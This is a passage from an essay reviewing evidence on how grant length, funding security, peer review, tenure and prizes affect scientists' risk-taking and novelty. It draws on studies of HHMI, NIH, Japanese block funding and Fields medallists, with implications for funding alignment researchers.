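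Myers and Tham suggest that untenured professors may face performance reviews on a schedule that makes a longer grant irrelevant. If so, a grant can't protect a researcher from publication pressure when her next employer will still count her papers. The difference between tenured and untenured professors could also reflect the reputation and resources that come with tenure, since tenure was not randomly assigned.

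Even the average effects that did show up were small. Funders who adjust their grants rarely double them, and Myers and Tham estimate that realistic changes of 15–30% would shift these choices by only one or two points. In their example, a US National Institutes of Health programme offered grants roughly 30% longer and 15% smaller than usual. Receiving one of these instead of a usual grant would change the chance of choosing a given strategy by about one point.

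Larger grants led professors to favour bigger versions of what they were already doing. They also seemed to reduce interest in new directions, though that result is weaker after correcting for multiple comparisons. So generous funding may not produce exploration by itself. Myers and Tham suggest that one reason may be that new projects need people with scarce skills, such as an unusually specialised postdoc, who can't be hired quickly even with more money.

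Neither the length nor the size of the grant changed how many professors said they would use it to make their work more accurate. Myers and Tham conclude that researchers neglect accuracy because nobody rewards it, not because they lack resources. These answers don't support the hope, sometimes held by supporters of insulation, that people with more time will check their work more carefully.

In a second exercise, each professor saw a short grant and said how large a longer one would have to be for her to like both equally. On average, professors would give up about $57,000 for an extra year, or around 7% of the short grant. When Myers and Tham grouped professors by traits such as age and how easily they could raise other money, the amount they would give up for an extra year ranged from about $44,000 in the group keenest on money to about $71,000 in the group keenest on time. They therefore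 expect the terms of a grant to matter more by changing who applies than by changing how the winners behave.

These are all stated choices, with nothing at stake for the people who made them. Myers and Tham checked for careless answers by comparing reported salaries with public records, and the two mostly matched. Respondents also had grants and publications similar to those of other professors. But each professor decided what "riskier" meant, and people may not do what they say they would. The survey tested longer grants for people who still had to publish, so it is only indirect evidence about insulation from publication pressure.

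### How reviewers score novel proposals

Most funders choose whom to support before the work begins. If reviewers give unusual ideas lower scores, researchers who want to explore them may never get the grants that would free them from publication pressure.

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a competition for short research proposals on hormone-related disease at a leading university. They randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, and hid the applicants' identities. They measured how close each evaluator was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's official medical keywords with those of the evaluator's papers.

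Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a review of 52 published experiments on peer review, including Boudreau's own, reports a gap of nearly one point between the closest and most distant evaluators. This is a large effect, since scores for the same proposal had a standard deviation of 1.7. In a simulation, relying only on the closest experts moved proposals by more than 30 places in the ranking.

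The evaluators who knew a topic best judged proposals on it most harshly, and Boudreau and colleagues argue that this is because they notice more flaws. The finding runs against critics' worry that insiders in alignment research are too kind to one another. But these evaluators didn't know whose ideas they were judging. In a field as small as alignment research, evaluators could often guess, and friendship or rivalry might then matter more than expertise.

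Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by counting how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. Evaluators' scores rose with a little novelty, then fell sharply for the most novel proposals. The fall was about the same whether the evaluator was close to the subject or far from it. A funder who brought in more distant evaluators could therefore expect higher scores in general, but no particular advantage for the most novel proposals.

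Although the experiment randomised evaluators, it could not randomise novelty, because making a proposal more novel also changes other things about it. Very novel proposals may also be vaguer or harder to carry out, and evaluators may have marked them down for that. The pattern held after many statistical controls, but it doesn't prove prejudice against new ideas. The scores also don't show which of the rejected proposals would have led to good research.

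### Reviewers who see one another's scores

Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested whether the way committees share opinions makes them cautious. They ran experiments inside two funding competitions, one for computational health projects and one for research on microbes in the body, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. According to Boudreau, each evaluator first scored a proposal alone, then saw a range of scores presented as other reviewers' and could revise her own. Lane and colleagues had invented the ranges and assigned them at random.

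Evaluators who saw invented scores lower than their own cut theirs by an average of 0.75 points, on scales that ran to eight or nine, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.43. Only two of the 761 evaluations moved away from the invented scores, and nobody changed a score in a small comparison group that saw no other scores. Lane and colleagues concluded that evaluators give more weight to negative information than to positive. They argued that sharing scores would therefore favour conservative projects, because novel ones tend to have visible weaknesses.

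Boudreau accepts that evaluators follow one another but doubts that low scores from others sway them more than high ones. An evaluator who has already given a high score has little room to raise it, so downward changes will look larger even if evaluators weigh high and low scores equally. Among evaluators who began with a score of four, five or six, the average changes were 0.62 down and 0.56 up. He calculates that the remaining difference is 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Lane and colleagues also didn't test whether low scores from others hurt novel proposals more than ordinary ones.

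The copying alone could still hurt unusual ideas. If a strange proposal impresses one reviewer and puts off four, sharing scores will probably pull the enthusiast's score towards the others. A funder that wants to support a few proposals because each has one strong advocate then loses the information it needs to choose them. This is an inference, since the experiment measured changes in scores and did not track the projects' outcomes.

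Discussion doesn't seem to make up for this. Boudreau's review describes a Finnish trial by Fogelholm and colleagues in which two matched panels judged the same 65 medical proposals. After discussion, the panels' scores differed by at least two points on a six-point scale for 26% of proposals. Averaging the scores reviewers gave before discussion would have cut that to 14%. Discussion also lowered scores on average, perhaps because reviewers became more cautious or because they learned of real flaws.

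### Judging before the work and after it

Reviewers of proposals agree to some extent. In a 1981 study that Boudreau recounts, new reviewers rated 150 applications that the US National Science Foundation had already judged, half of them funded and half narrowly rejected. The new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.60 to 0.66, but they would have reversed the funding decision for a quarter or more of the applications.

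Boudreau concludes that peer review filters out weak work fairly well but ranks good work poorly. He also finds that deadlines, payments and training change how reviewers behave much more than what they decide, while the choice of reviewer changes the decision. For a funder of exploratory research, these findings favour a light initial check that removes incompetent or incoherent proposals without closely ranking the rest. A fine ranking adds little information and may remove the most novel ideas before anyone has tried them.

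The lemonade and prospecting games provide another reason to hold a serious review later on. Players who knew that their late results would count worked hard and explored, while many players whom nobody judged put in less effort. If these results apply to research, tolerating failure works best when limited to the early period.

Waiting also removes most of the doubt about whether the researcher can do what she promises, because reviewers judge finished work instead of a proposal. Boudreau points out that they still have to predict whether the result is correct, how widely it applies and how much it will matter in the long run. A late panel would have the same difficulty with frontier work as an early one, and its members could copy one another just as easily. The funder would still have to choose them carefully and collect their scores before they talked.

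## Comparing long, flexible funding with short project grants

Ederer and Manso's volunteers had about an hour to find a better lemonade recipe, but scientists need years to do their work. To test the same idea on scientists, economists track people whose funders already pay on different terms. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares American biologists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. HHMI's terms are close to those Manso's model favours.

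### What each funder asks for

The usual NIH grant, the R01, pays for a project. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2012) describe the application process in *NIH Peer Review*. A scientist submits a detailed plan, three members of an expert committee review it, and the whole committee discusses roughly the stronger half of the applications. The NIH then funds proposals in order of score until the money runs out, which covers about one in five. The average award is $1.7 million over three to five years. Committees put so much weight on preliminary results that applicants have often finished two of a proposal's three aims before they apply, so in practice the grant works rather like a prize for completed research.

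R01 holders do have some freedom. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi proposed three projects to the NIH. The reviewers advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. The NIH funded him anyway, and he put nearly all his effort into the third project, which later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. But by his own account, his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not produced strong results in time.

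HHMI chooses people instead of projects. Candidates send a résumé and a short, broad summary of their plans, according to José Luis Ricón's critique of this research on Nintil. A 2026 panel at UC Davis advised applicants to one of HHMI's current programmes to write as though their funding were already unrestricted, and to describe two or three broad directions, each about the size of one NIH R01 grant.

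When Azoulay and colleagues did their study, an HHMI appointment lasted five years and HHMI often renewed it, according to MIT News. Scientists who lost the appointment got two more years of support, while an NIH grant stopped at once if the NIH didn't renew it. HHMI now appoints investigators for seven years, with no limit on renewals.

### How HHMI reviews its investigators

HHMI gives its investigators a lot of freedom but still evaluates them. According to *Investigator Program*, a UT Dallas notice for faculty, a panel assesses each investigator's work before HHMI's scientific leaders decide on renewal. In Bovens's terms, the investigators answer to a forum that can end their support.

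The first review is lenient. Azoulay and colleagues report that investigators expect it to depend more on whether they have started new, uncertain projects than on what they have achieved. The renewal data support this, since performance affected the second review much more than the first. With five-year terms, a scientist would have had about ten years before her results counted fully.

Ricón puts HHMI's renewal rate at over 80% and the median length of support at 16 years, whereas the chance of renewing an R01 starts at about 30%. The risk of losing HHMI support still adds up over successive reviews. If HHMI renewed exactly 80% of investigators at each review, 36% would lose their appointment by the end of the second.

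Under HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, an investigator whose review goes badly generally keeps the appointment for two more years, and HHMI will not extend this period. This time to adjust resembles the severance pay in the lemonade experiment.

HHMI investigators still face some of the same pressures as other biologists. The appointment pays their salary and only part of their research costs, so many still apply for R01s, and their students need papers in good journals to find jobs. Azoulay and colleagues therefore tested a longer horizon and more tolerance of failure in people who kept publishing. Many supporters of insulating alignment researchers from publication pressure want a bigger change than that.

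### How the comparison works

Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995, and tracked their work through 2006. Their main comparison group was 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. A second group was 92 holders of MERIT awards, which the NIH gives to highly promising projects.

HHMI selects exceptional scientists, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of its funding terms by including the effect of their talent. Azoulay and colleagues used two statistical methods to address this.

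The first is propensity-score weighting. The researcher estimates each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from facts such as her publications, funding and career age, then gives more weight to comparison scientists who look like appointees. In a common version, a comparison scientist whose estimated chance is $p$ gets a weight of

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so someone with a 50% chance counts as one person and someone with a 10% chance counts as a ninth of a person. The weighted comparison group then resembles the appointees in everything that went into the estimate. It may still differ in anything left out.

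The second method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose appointees averaged four hit papers before their appointment and nine after it, while the comparison group went from three to five over the same years. The appointees finish four papers ahead, but they started one ahead, so the method attributes three papers to the appointment. This removes any fixed difference in talent. It overestimates the appointment's effect if the appointees were already improving faster and would have continued to do so without it.

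### More hits, more flops and some new topics

Combining the two methods, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's total output by 39% and the number of her papers among the most cited 1% by 96%. They estimated that it also raised her number of flops by 35%, where a flop is a paper with fewer citations, adjusted for age, than her least-cited paper from before the appointment.

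They treat the flops as evidence of risk-taking, because a funder that merely picked brilliant people, without changing how they worked, would have no reason to see more failures. This argument is weaker than it looks, because anyone who publishes more will publish more weak papers. If total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The share that became hits did rise, by about 41%, which could be because the investigators took good risks or because they were simply improving.

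The evidence on exploration comes mostly from keywords. HHMI investigators changed the keywords of their papers more after their appointment than the prizewinners did over the same period, and a wider range of journals cited their work. MIT News reported that, in the 2009 working paper, the investigators introduced about 10% more variety in keywords than the prizewinners.

There is less evidence that the HHMI biologists' topics were new to science. Ricón points out that the estimated effect on the age of their keywords was only about 0.027 years, or ten days, and was not statistically significant with difference-in-differences alone. So HHMI's terms may have encouraged biologists to move into subjects that were new to them without bringing them much closer to the frontier. That would be a smaller benefit in a field like alignment, where funders want researchers to try approaches that nobody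 has tried.

### Did HHMI make them better or choose them well?

Ricón found no attempt to challenge the study among the 400 or more works that cite it, which worried him because the effect was so large. He compares the two groups before and after the appointments, without statistical adjustment.

| HHMI average divided by prizewinners' average | Before appointment | End of career |
|---|---|---|
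| publications | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| papers in the top 5% by citations | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| papers in the top 1% by citations | 2.28 | 2.65 |
| NIH funding | 1.35 | 0.82 |

Before HHMI funded them, its scientists already had more than twice as many top papers as the comparison group. The later figures presumably include these early papers, which would make the improvement look smaller, but most of the final gap existed at the start.

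Weighting is supposed to correct for this, but Ricón doubts that it can. The model of who gets an appointment explains only 16% of the variation in who got one. HHMI interviews its candidates, and its judges may notice things in a conversation or a paper that publication counts miss. If these things also predict success, the estimate attributes to HHMI's funding terms some of the success that is due to its judges' skill at choosing scientists.

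He compares the problem to picking fund managers. Among a hundred managers with excellent returns over five years, some are skilled and others were lucky, but their records look the same. Over the next five years, only the lucky ones' returns fall. Similarly, if HHMI's judges can spot skill, its scientists will pull ahead of prizewinners with equally good early records even if the appointment doesn't improve their work. The prizewinners' output of top papers did decline, and Azoulay and colleagues don't explain why.

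Difference-in-differences can't fix this, because a decline in the lucky group looks the same as a benefit to the other group. Weighting might make the problem worse, since it gives the most weight to the prizewinners with the best early records, some of which depended most on luck. This could help explain why the estimate for top papers falls from 96% to 43% when Azoulay and colleagues use difference-in-differences without the weights. They acknowledge that existing trends are more likely to bias the larger figure.

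Azoulay and colleagues anticipated much of this. They interviewed HHMI's administrators about what the judges look for and put measures of it into the model, such as how many high-impact papers a scientist had led since leaving her mentor's laboratory. They also think HHMI is unlikely to have picked people who were about to branch out anyway, because the two groups were well matched beforehand in the novelty of their topics and the range of journals citing them. Similar people also judge the early-career prizes, so HHMI's panel probably has no special talent for spotting such people.

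Scientists inclined towards exploratory work also couldn't simply apply to HHMI, because in the 1990s universities had to nominate them. Ricón replies that universities knew what HHMI liked and could nominate accordingly. Azoulay and colleagues concede that they can't rule out the possibility that the judges were good at recognising scientists who would have done pioneering work anyway.

The gap between HHMI investigators and MERIT holders was smaller than the gap between HHMI investigators and the prizewinners. In the working paper's figures, HHMI investigators had three times as many papers in the top 1% as the prizewinners, but 50% more than MERIT holders. They had about as many in the top 5% as MERIT holders. MERIT holders may have been closer to HHMI investigators in ability. But Ricón lists MERIT among the NIH awards that resemble HHMI's, and if their terms are similar and the terms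 matter, that would also make the gap smaller.

### Money, prestige and scale

HHMI gives its scientists more money as well as more time. It pays about $1 million a year by Ricón's estimate, while an average R01 is $340,000 to $570,000. Some of HHMI's money probably replaced NIH grants, since its investigators went from having 35% more NIH funding than the prizewinners to having 18% less. They probably still had more funding overall. In Myers and Tham's survey, professors said they would use larger grants mainly to expand their current projects, so extra money could explain the additional papers more easily than the changes of topic.

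The HHMI name may also draw attention to papers that would otherwise have had fewer citations and attract better students. HHMI investigators trained an average of 1.13 scientists who went on to win early-career prizes, compared with 0.24 for the prizewinners. Azoulay and colleagues think that adventurous young researchers may have sought out HHMI laboratories. If so, part of the benefit came from gathering such people in a few places, and a funder who offered everyone the same terms would not reproduce that part.

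HHMI also draws on a narrow group. In The Transmitter's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for investigator program*, the neuroscientist Cory Miller complains that the vast majority of researchers HHMI picks trained in the laboratory of an earlier HHMI investigator. Each investigator now gets about $11 million over seven years, according to the same article. Ricón notes that Azoulay doesn't know how well the model would scale. A model that works for 73 biologists with long records of success may not work for a 25-year-old alignment researcher with two forum posts, because the funder has much less evidence to judge by.

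Even the difference in grant length has shrunk. Azoulay and colleagues wrote that a typical R01 lasts three years, but that figure reflects grants going back to 1960. Ricón found that by 2011 fewer than a tenth of R01s were that short. The two kinds of funding now differ mostly in how they choose people and what happens at renewal.

Ricón concludes that the data are compatible with a 96% increase but can't support a strong claim about its cause. His caution seems right about the size of the effect. The estimate stays well above zero under both methods, so long, tolerant funding probably helped these scientists somewhat, but nobody can say how much of the remaining 43% is due to selection. Azoulay told MIT News that the study was "the first word on the topic, not the last", and that it did not imply the NIH should turn itself into HHMI.

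### The NIH's own version

The NIH has a similar scheme, the Director's Pioneer Award, which gives scientists about $700,000 a year for five years based on a résumé and a broad plan. Ricón reviews an evaluation that compared 35 Pioneers from 2004 to 2006 with HHMI investigators, matched R01 holders, randomly chosen R01 holders and finalists who narrowly missed the award. The evaluators also asked 94 experts to rate 1,923 papers for impact and innovation, which made the comparison less reliant on citations.

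Overall, Pioneers and HHMI investigators ranked highest and about equal, followed by the finalists, the matched R01 holders and the randomly selected R01 holders. The experts rated HHMI investigators' papers slightly above the Pioneers'. The gap between Pioneers and R01 holders was wide. The 25th percentile of the Pioneers' ratings was about equal to the 75th percentile of the matched group's.

Even the finalists, who should make the best comparison because they came so close to winning, had slightly fewer citations than the winners before the award. The judges were therefore probably not choosing at random among equals, so better papers from the winners don't prove that the award helped. An earlier evaluation found that 80% of unsuccessful applicants pursued their ideas at least in part, using other grants or no funding, and 24% pursued them in full. For most of these applicants, the award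 would have affected how far they explored their ideas more than whether they explored them.

The Pioneers did appear to take risks. Of the 21 the evaluators interviewed, seven had changed their research plans and six thought their project had failed. An R01 holder in the same position would have had a harder time renewing the grant.

Whether the award is good value depends on what the NIH wants. For the same money, it could have funded enough randomly chosen R01 grants to produce about twice as many papers, and most such sets of grants would have received more citations in total. A funder who wants a few exceptional papers would care more about how many of those it gets per dollar, which the evaluation doesn't give.

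Funding many projects and stopping most of them early might be a cheaper way to get breakthroughs. Ricón discusses a model that Vilkkumaa and colleagues use to recommend this. He objects that the model treats the supply of projects as fixed. Scientists propose what they think a funder will support, and if they expect to be cut off early, they won't propose projects that need ten years.

### Block funding in Japan

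HHMI and the Pioneer programme both select researchers rigorously before giving them freedom. Japan's national universities made it possible to study freedom without much selection. Their professors have traditionally received block funding for research, very roughly $25,000 a year for each professor's group, regardless of past performance, and they can also compete for project grants.

In *Funding model and creativity in science*, Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018) asked researchers how they had funded the work behind their papers from 2001 to 2006, and analysed answers from 1,399 professors. They counted a project as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the university's internal funds, and three quarters of projects met this threshold. They measured novelty with the first of the journal-pair scores that Bornmann and colleagues tested, which is higher when a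 paper cites rarer pairs of journals.

They expected competition to make research more conventional, but competitively funded papers scored 0.35 higher on average, after adjusting for field, team size and other factors. The score is a logarithm, so the journal pairs at the unusual end of a competitively funded paper's references were about 30% less common. The difference is modest, about a sixth of the standard deviation among papers, but the average combines groups that differed a good deal.

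| Researchers | Novelty of competitively funded papers minus block-funded ones |
|---|---|
| associate and full professors | +0.60 |
| assistant professors | −0.34 |
| men | +0.40 |
| women | −0.55 |
| top seven universities | +0.89 |
| other universities | +0.25 |

Among assistant professors and among women, papers supported by block funding were more novel than those supported by competitive funding. The difference between junior and senior researchers is the most reliable of these results. Women led only 5% of the papers, and the difference between men and women was no longer statistically significant when Wang and colleagues tried other definitions of competitive funding. The difference between top and other universities could easily be due to chance.

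Across all types of funding, junior researchers' papers were about as novel as those of senior colleagues. Wang and colleagues suggest that reviewers tolerate a strange idea from a famous professor but reject it from an unknown one. A junior researcher who wins a grant may also feel bound to deliver exactly what she promised, because her next grant depends on it.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by asking whether each project had gone as planned. If it had, the grant probably didn't change its course, and any difference in novelty should come from which projects reviewers chose. Among these projects, the effect of competitive funding on novelty was 0.79 points lower for junior researchers than for senior ones. Among projects that had changed course, the gap was 2.06 points. So reviewers seem to pass over novel proposals from junior researchers, and the grants seem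 to make the winners' work more conventional. The evidence for the second effect is thin, since the difference between the two gaps is significant only at the 10% level, and Wang and colleagues call some of their assumptions "perhaps heroic". They also mention that junior researchers may just be worse at managing large grants.

The study can't show whether unconditional money leads to more failed exploration or more idling, because it began with published papers. A block-funded professor who spent five years on a bold idea and published nothing would not appear in it, and neither would one who did no work.

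### Where the studies agree

*Incentives and Creativity* and the Japanese study conflict less than they may seem to. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), a review of competitive funding, cites evidence that rewarding long-term success leads to more breakthroughs, and also that competitive funding is associated with more novelty than block funding. These findings are compatible because HHMI funding is itself extremely competitive, with about 20 appointments a year. HHMI differs from the R01 system in how it treats researchers after selecting them, while Japanese block funding involves no selection. In both studies, money given after careful selection was associated with more unusual or influential work, and much of the advantage seems to come from the selection itself.

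The terms of funding also seem to matter most to researchers who are not yet established. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes Veugelers and colleagues' study of the European Research Council, which awards large competitive grants. Early-career winners were more likely to do risky research than unsuccessful applicants, but advanced researchers showed no such effect. The selection process penalised high-risk work. In Japan, too, the way research was funded affected novelty most clearly among junior researchers. A related problem is that scientists have had to wait longer for their first R01 grant from the NIH, on average 7.25 years after the doctorate in 1965 and 12.8 years in 2005, according to Azoulay and colleagues.

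Myers and Tham's survey seems to suggest the opposite, because only tenured professors said that a longer grant would make them choose riskier projects. But Myers and Tham asked only about length, and a European Research Council grant also brings money and standing, which may give a young scientist some of the security that a tenured professor already has.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) uses propensity-score weighting, as Azoulay and colleagues did, to compare successful and unsuccessful applicants for a British medical research award. The winners published no more papers and received no more citations, but they brought in considerably more research income, especially as leaders of their own projects. Part of that income may be the award itself. If the rest came from later grants, the award improved its winners' funding prospects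 without improving their measured output, as one would expect if it worked through prestige. The analysis did not measure novelty, so it may have missed an increase in exploratory work.

None of these studies followed researchers who had stopped publishing. HHMI's investigators published more than their peers, and the other programmes' evaluators also judged scientists largely by their papers. The evidence supports giving researchers time and a free choice of topic when they publish their findings, but it doesn't show what happens when they don't have to publish.

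Funders could have learned more from two other programmes. Canada's health research agency spent about a sixth of its budget on seven-year grants for people instead of projects, then closed the scheme because it distributed the money so unequally. Ricón could find no analysis of whether the grants had produced better science. The NIH gives about 6,000 scientists in its own laboratories long-term funding and considerable intellectual freedom. They are closer to full insulation than anyone at HHMI, but Azoulay and colleagues say the programme is so opaque about how it allocates money and effort that outsiders can hardly assess it.

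## How researchers change once tenure or a prize makes them secure

Tenure is the permanent job that an American university gives a professor who passes a probation of several years; one who fails has to leave. A professor with tenure can publish little and keep her salary, so economists can compare the same person's work before and after much of the pressure to publish lifts. Tenure also covers far more people than the Howard Hughes programme.

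*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, followed 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after. It treated promotion from assistant to associate professor as the moment of tenure, which is usually but not always the case.

### Output peaks just before tenure

On average, professors publish more each year until the year before tenure, and then stay close to that peak. However, output falls after tenure in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science, while it stays steady in the other ten disciplines studied, which include biology, chemistry and physics.

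Researchers in those ten disciplines mostly work in laboratories. Tripodi suggested in Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work* that teams and steady funding may keep laboratory scientists productive. A biologist with tenure still needs grants and papers, much as the Howard Hughes investigators did. Tenure probably relieves less pressure for her than for a sociologist who works alone, so the five fields where output falls likely better show the effect of insulation from that pressure.

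Very few professors in any field stopped publishing after tenure, and many published at more than twice their earlier rate. Most laboratory scientists published more after tenure, while most professors in the other five fields published less. The gap between prolific and less prolific professors narrowed until the year before tenure, then widened again. The lemonade players on a flat wage split in a similar way, with some working carefully and others hardly at all.

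Age could explain some of this, since researchers' output tends to rise and then fall over a career. To check, Tripodi and colleagues grouped professors by how many years after the doctorate they got tenure, which was between six and 14 for most of them. Each group's output levelled off around its own tenure year. If age were responsible, the early and late groups would have levelled off the same number of years after the doctorate.

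They also looked at people with similar doctorates who had not had a tenure decision. Some had not received tenure by the end of the study, some had moved to Britain, Germany or France, and some worked for US government agencies. Another comparison group was staff at two large universities whose jobs could not lead to tenure. Output changed smoothly in all these groups. This doesn't prove that tenure affects the pace of publishing, because universities don't grant tenure at random, but the link between the two looks solid.

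### More new topics, fewer hits

After tenure, a smaller share of professors' papers ranked among the most cited 5% for their year and subfield, and the number of such papers per professor generally fell. Over the 11-year period, professors tended to write their most cited paper before tenure, whereas in the comparison samples it was equally likely to come anywhere in a researcher's sequence of papers.

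A decline in researchers' work after tenure could mean that pressure brings out their best, but some decline would follow even if nobody changed how they worked. Universities give tenure to people who have just had successes, and some of those successes were luck. Their later results would tend to be worse, just as fund managers tend to do worse after a lucky year.

Tripodi and colleagues tested whether professors explored new topics by linking each professor's papers that shared references, then using an algorithm to sort the linked papers into topics. About two thirds of professors took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped an old one. Almost all kept at least one old topic. In every discipline, professors published less often on their old topics after tenure, so laboratory scientists kept up their output by adding new topics.

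The two-thirds figure does not show that tenure caused professors to start new topics, because many researchers would start one in any five years.

Tripodi and colleagues also tested whether the papers were new to science as a whole. They counted a paper as novel if the more unusual pairs of journals in its references were rarer than chance would produce. After tenure, the chance that a paper was novel rose by only 1.6 percentage points when they compared each professor's own papers within the same subfield, and by 0.7 points when they compared papers in the same journal. The increase was gradual, with no obvious jump at tenure, so it might come from experience or seniority.

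*Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), a Kellogg Insight article from the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that professors "almost always" published their most novel paper after tenure, but the study found only a tendency. In the article, Tripodi recommends that organisations that want innovation give people some security, though the researchers also stress that their patterns don't establish cause.

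About 5,000 professors started a new topic after tenure, and their papers on new topics became hits more often than the papers they were still writing on old ones. This suggests that exploring did not cause the drop in hits. Their pre-tenure papers on the topics they later kept had the highest hit rate. So the old topics were yielding hits less often than before, and moving on seems to have helped. This comparison leaves out anyone who tried a new topic and got no papers from it, which makes the new topics look more successful than they were.

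### Economists after tenure

Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* They tracked 980 economics and finance professors from leading departments for five years before tenure and ten years after, counting their papers in 51 leading journals. A "homerun" was a paper among the 10% most cited of its year, and a "bomb" was one among the 10% least cited. They reasoned that professors who took more risks would produce more of both.

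| Professors | Papers, first two years after tenure | Papers, next eight years | Homeruns, first two years | Homeruns, next eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | −30% | −15% | −30% | −35% |
| first tenured at US public universities | −36% | −16% | −43% | −44% |
| first tenured at US private universities | −30% | −12% | −25% | −32% |

Brogaard and colleagues attributed much of the early drop to timing, because people get tenure when their research has just gone well. Timing can't easily explain the next eight years, when bombs increased by 35%. The chance that a given paper was a homerun fell from 20% in the tenure year to 15% ten years later. They concluded that tenured economists take fewer risks and do weaker work.

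The researchers tested this result in several ways. Heavier committee work after tenure probably doesn't explain it, because a busy researcher would presumably drop her weakest projects first, and the number of weak papers rose. Professors who started at ten elite universities showed the same declines of 15% and 35% in the later years. So did an older group whose papers had all been out for at least ten years, which counts against the idea that readers were slow to notice good work.

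A fall in the number of homeruns doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are taking less risk. If 90 of 100 safe projects lead to papers and 15% of those papers are homeruns, the safe projects produce 13.5 homeruns. If only 30 of 100 risky projects lead to papers but 30% of those papers are homeruns, the risky projects produce nine. A researcher who switched from safe projects to risky ones would therefore publish fewer papers and fewer homeruns, but the share of her papers that were homeruns would double. Among the economists, that share fell. They could still have been taking more risk, but only if successful risky papers attracted fewer citations than safe ones, either because they are no better or because economists don't appreciate them.

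Brogaard and colleagues also tested directly whether economists branched out by publishing with a new co-author, in a new journal or in a new subject area. After accounting for individual differences and years of experience, they found that tenure made no clear difference to any of these. Unlike Tripodi and colleagues' count of new topics, this test compares rates before and after tenure.

However, the test is coarse because it sorts journals into only 12 areas, such as labour economics and finance. It might miss a move from studying minimum wages to studying discrimination, since both can fall under labour economics. An economist who took up epidemiology and published in medical journals would look idle, because none of those papers would count.

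The two studies' data conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found fewer highly cited papers after tenure, and Tripodi and colleagues also found falling output in economics. They disagree about exploration because one group looked mainly at how papers turned out and the other at what went into them. A professor can combine unusual sources and still produce work that isn't useful. If "risk" means trying unfamiliar things, my best reading is that risk-taking increases slightly after tenure across the sciences, with no good evidence that it does in economics.

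### What Fields medallists do next

Mathematicians offer a cleaner comparison because luck plays a part in who wins the Fields Medal. The medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, goes to two to four people under 40 every four years. Oded Schramm missed the age limit for the 2002 medal by about three weeks. Harish-Chandra lost out in 1958 because one committee member thought he belonged to a school of mathematics that already had a winner.

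Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Prizes and Productivity*, used this luck to compare 47 medallists with 43 "contenders", who had heavily cited early work and other major prizes but never got the medal. Before 40, both groups published about 3.4 papers a year. Because the contenders had been just as successful, a return to normal after a lucky streak should affect both groups equally.

After the medal, the winners' output fell by about 24% relative to the contenders'. In any given year, they were about 12 percentage points less likely to publish at all and 16 points less likely to produce exceptionally cited work. They also took on slightly fewer students.

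Medallists also changed fields much more than contenders did. Borjas and Doran used a classification of mathematics into 73 fields and counted the papers each person published outside their two main early fields and the fields closest to them. Before the medal year, these made up about 5% of either group's papers. Afterwards they made up 10% for contenders and 25% for medallists, a far larger shift than any in the tenure studies.

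Changing field takes time. A paper in an unfamiliar field came about 0.2 years later than it otherwise would have. Borjas and Doran estimated that the medal raised the chance of such a move by about 15 percentage points per paper, and the mathematicians were publishing about four papers a year when the medal came, so the time lost each year is roughly

$$0.15 \times 4 \times 0.2 = 0.12$$

or 12% of a year. That would account for half of the 24% drop. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that a good part of what looks like slacking was the cost of learning something new. The other half could be leisure, invitations to speak, or harder problems within the same field.

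Stephen Smale won the Fields Medal partly for solving a famous problem about shapes in many dimensions. Soon afterwards he told a young physicist that he was working on oscillators, such as pendulums and springs, which the physicist thought absurdly elementary. A mathematician without Smale's secure reputation might have worried about looking foolish. The work became part of the mathematical foundation of chaos theory.

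Besides freedom from pressure, a medal brings fame, job offers and the attention of other fields, none of which come with an ordinary long grant. Prizes also differ in their effects. Borjas and Doran cite a study by Chan and colleagues in which winners of the John Bates Clark Medal, a prize for young economists, became more productive. Mathematics committees have to wait for a proof, but Borjas and Doran suspect that economics committees can spot a promising line of work before it is finished and so pick people who are about to do well.

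### Why papers after a change of direction get fewer citations

In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues measured the penalty for changing direction across 37 million papers and 1.8 million patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cites with the journals its author had cited over the previous three years. The resulting score is near zero when the author draws on the same literature as before, and near one when almost all of it is new to her. For example, three researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 had scores of 0.18, 0.51 and 0.95.

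The further researchers moved from their previous work, the less likely their papers were to reach the top 5% by citations. This pattern, called the pivot penalty, also appears in patents. The penalty would be a serious objection to funding people to explore if low citations meant poor work.

Researchers may change direction because their old work is going badly, in which case the move itself doesn't cause the penalty. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that pushed or pulled researchers into new areas, such as the retraction of earlier papers and the arrival of COVID-19. They found the penalty there too, so it isn't limited to researchers whose old work was going badly.

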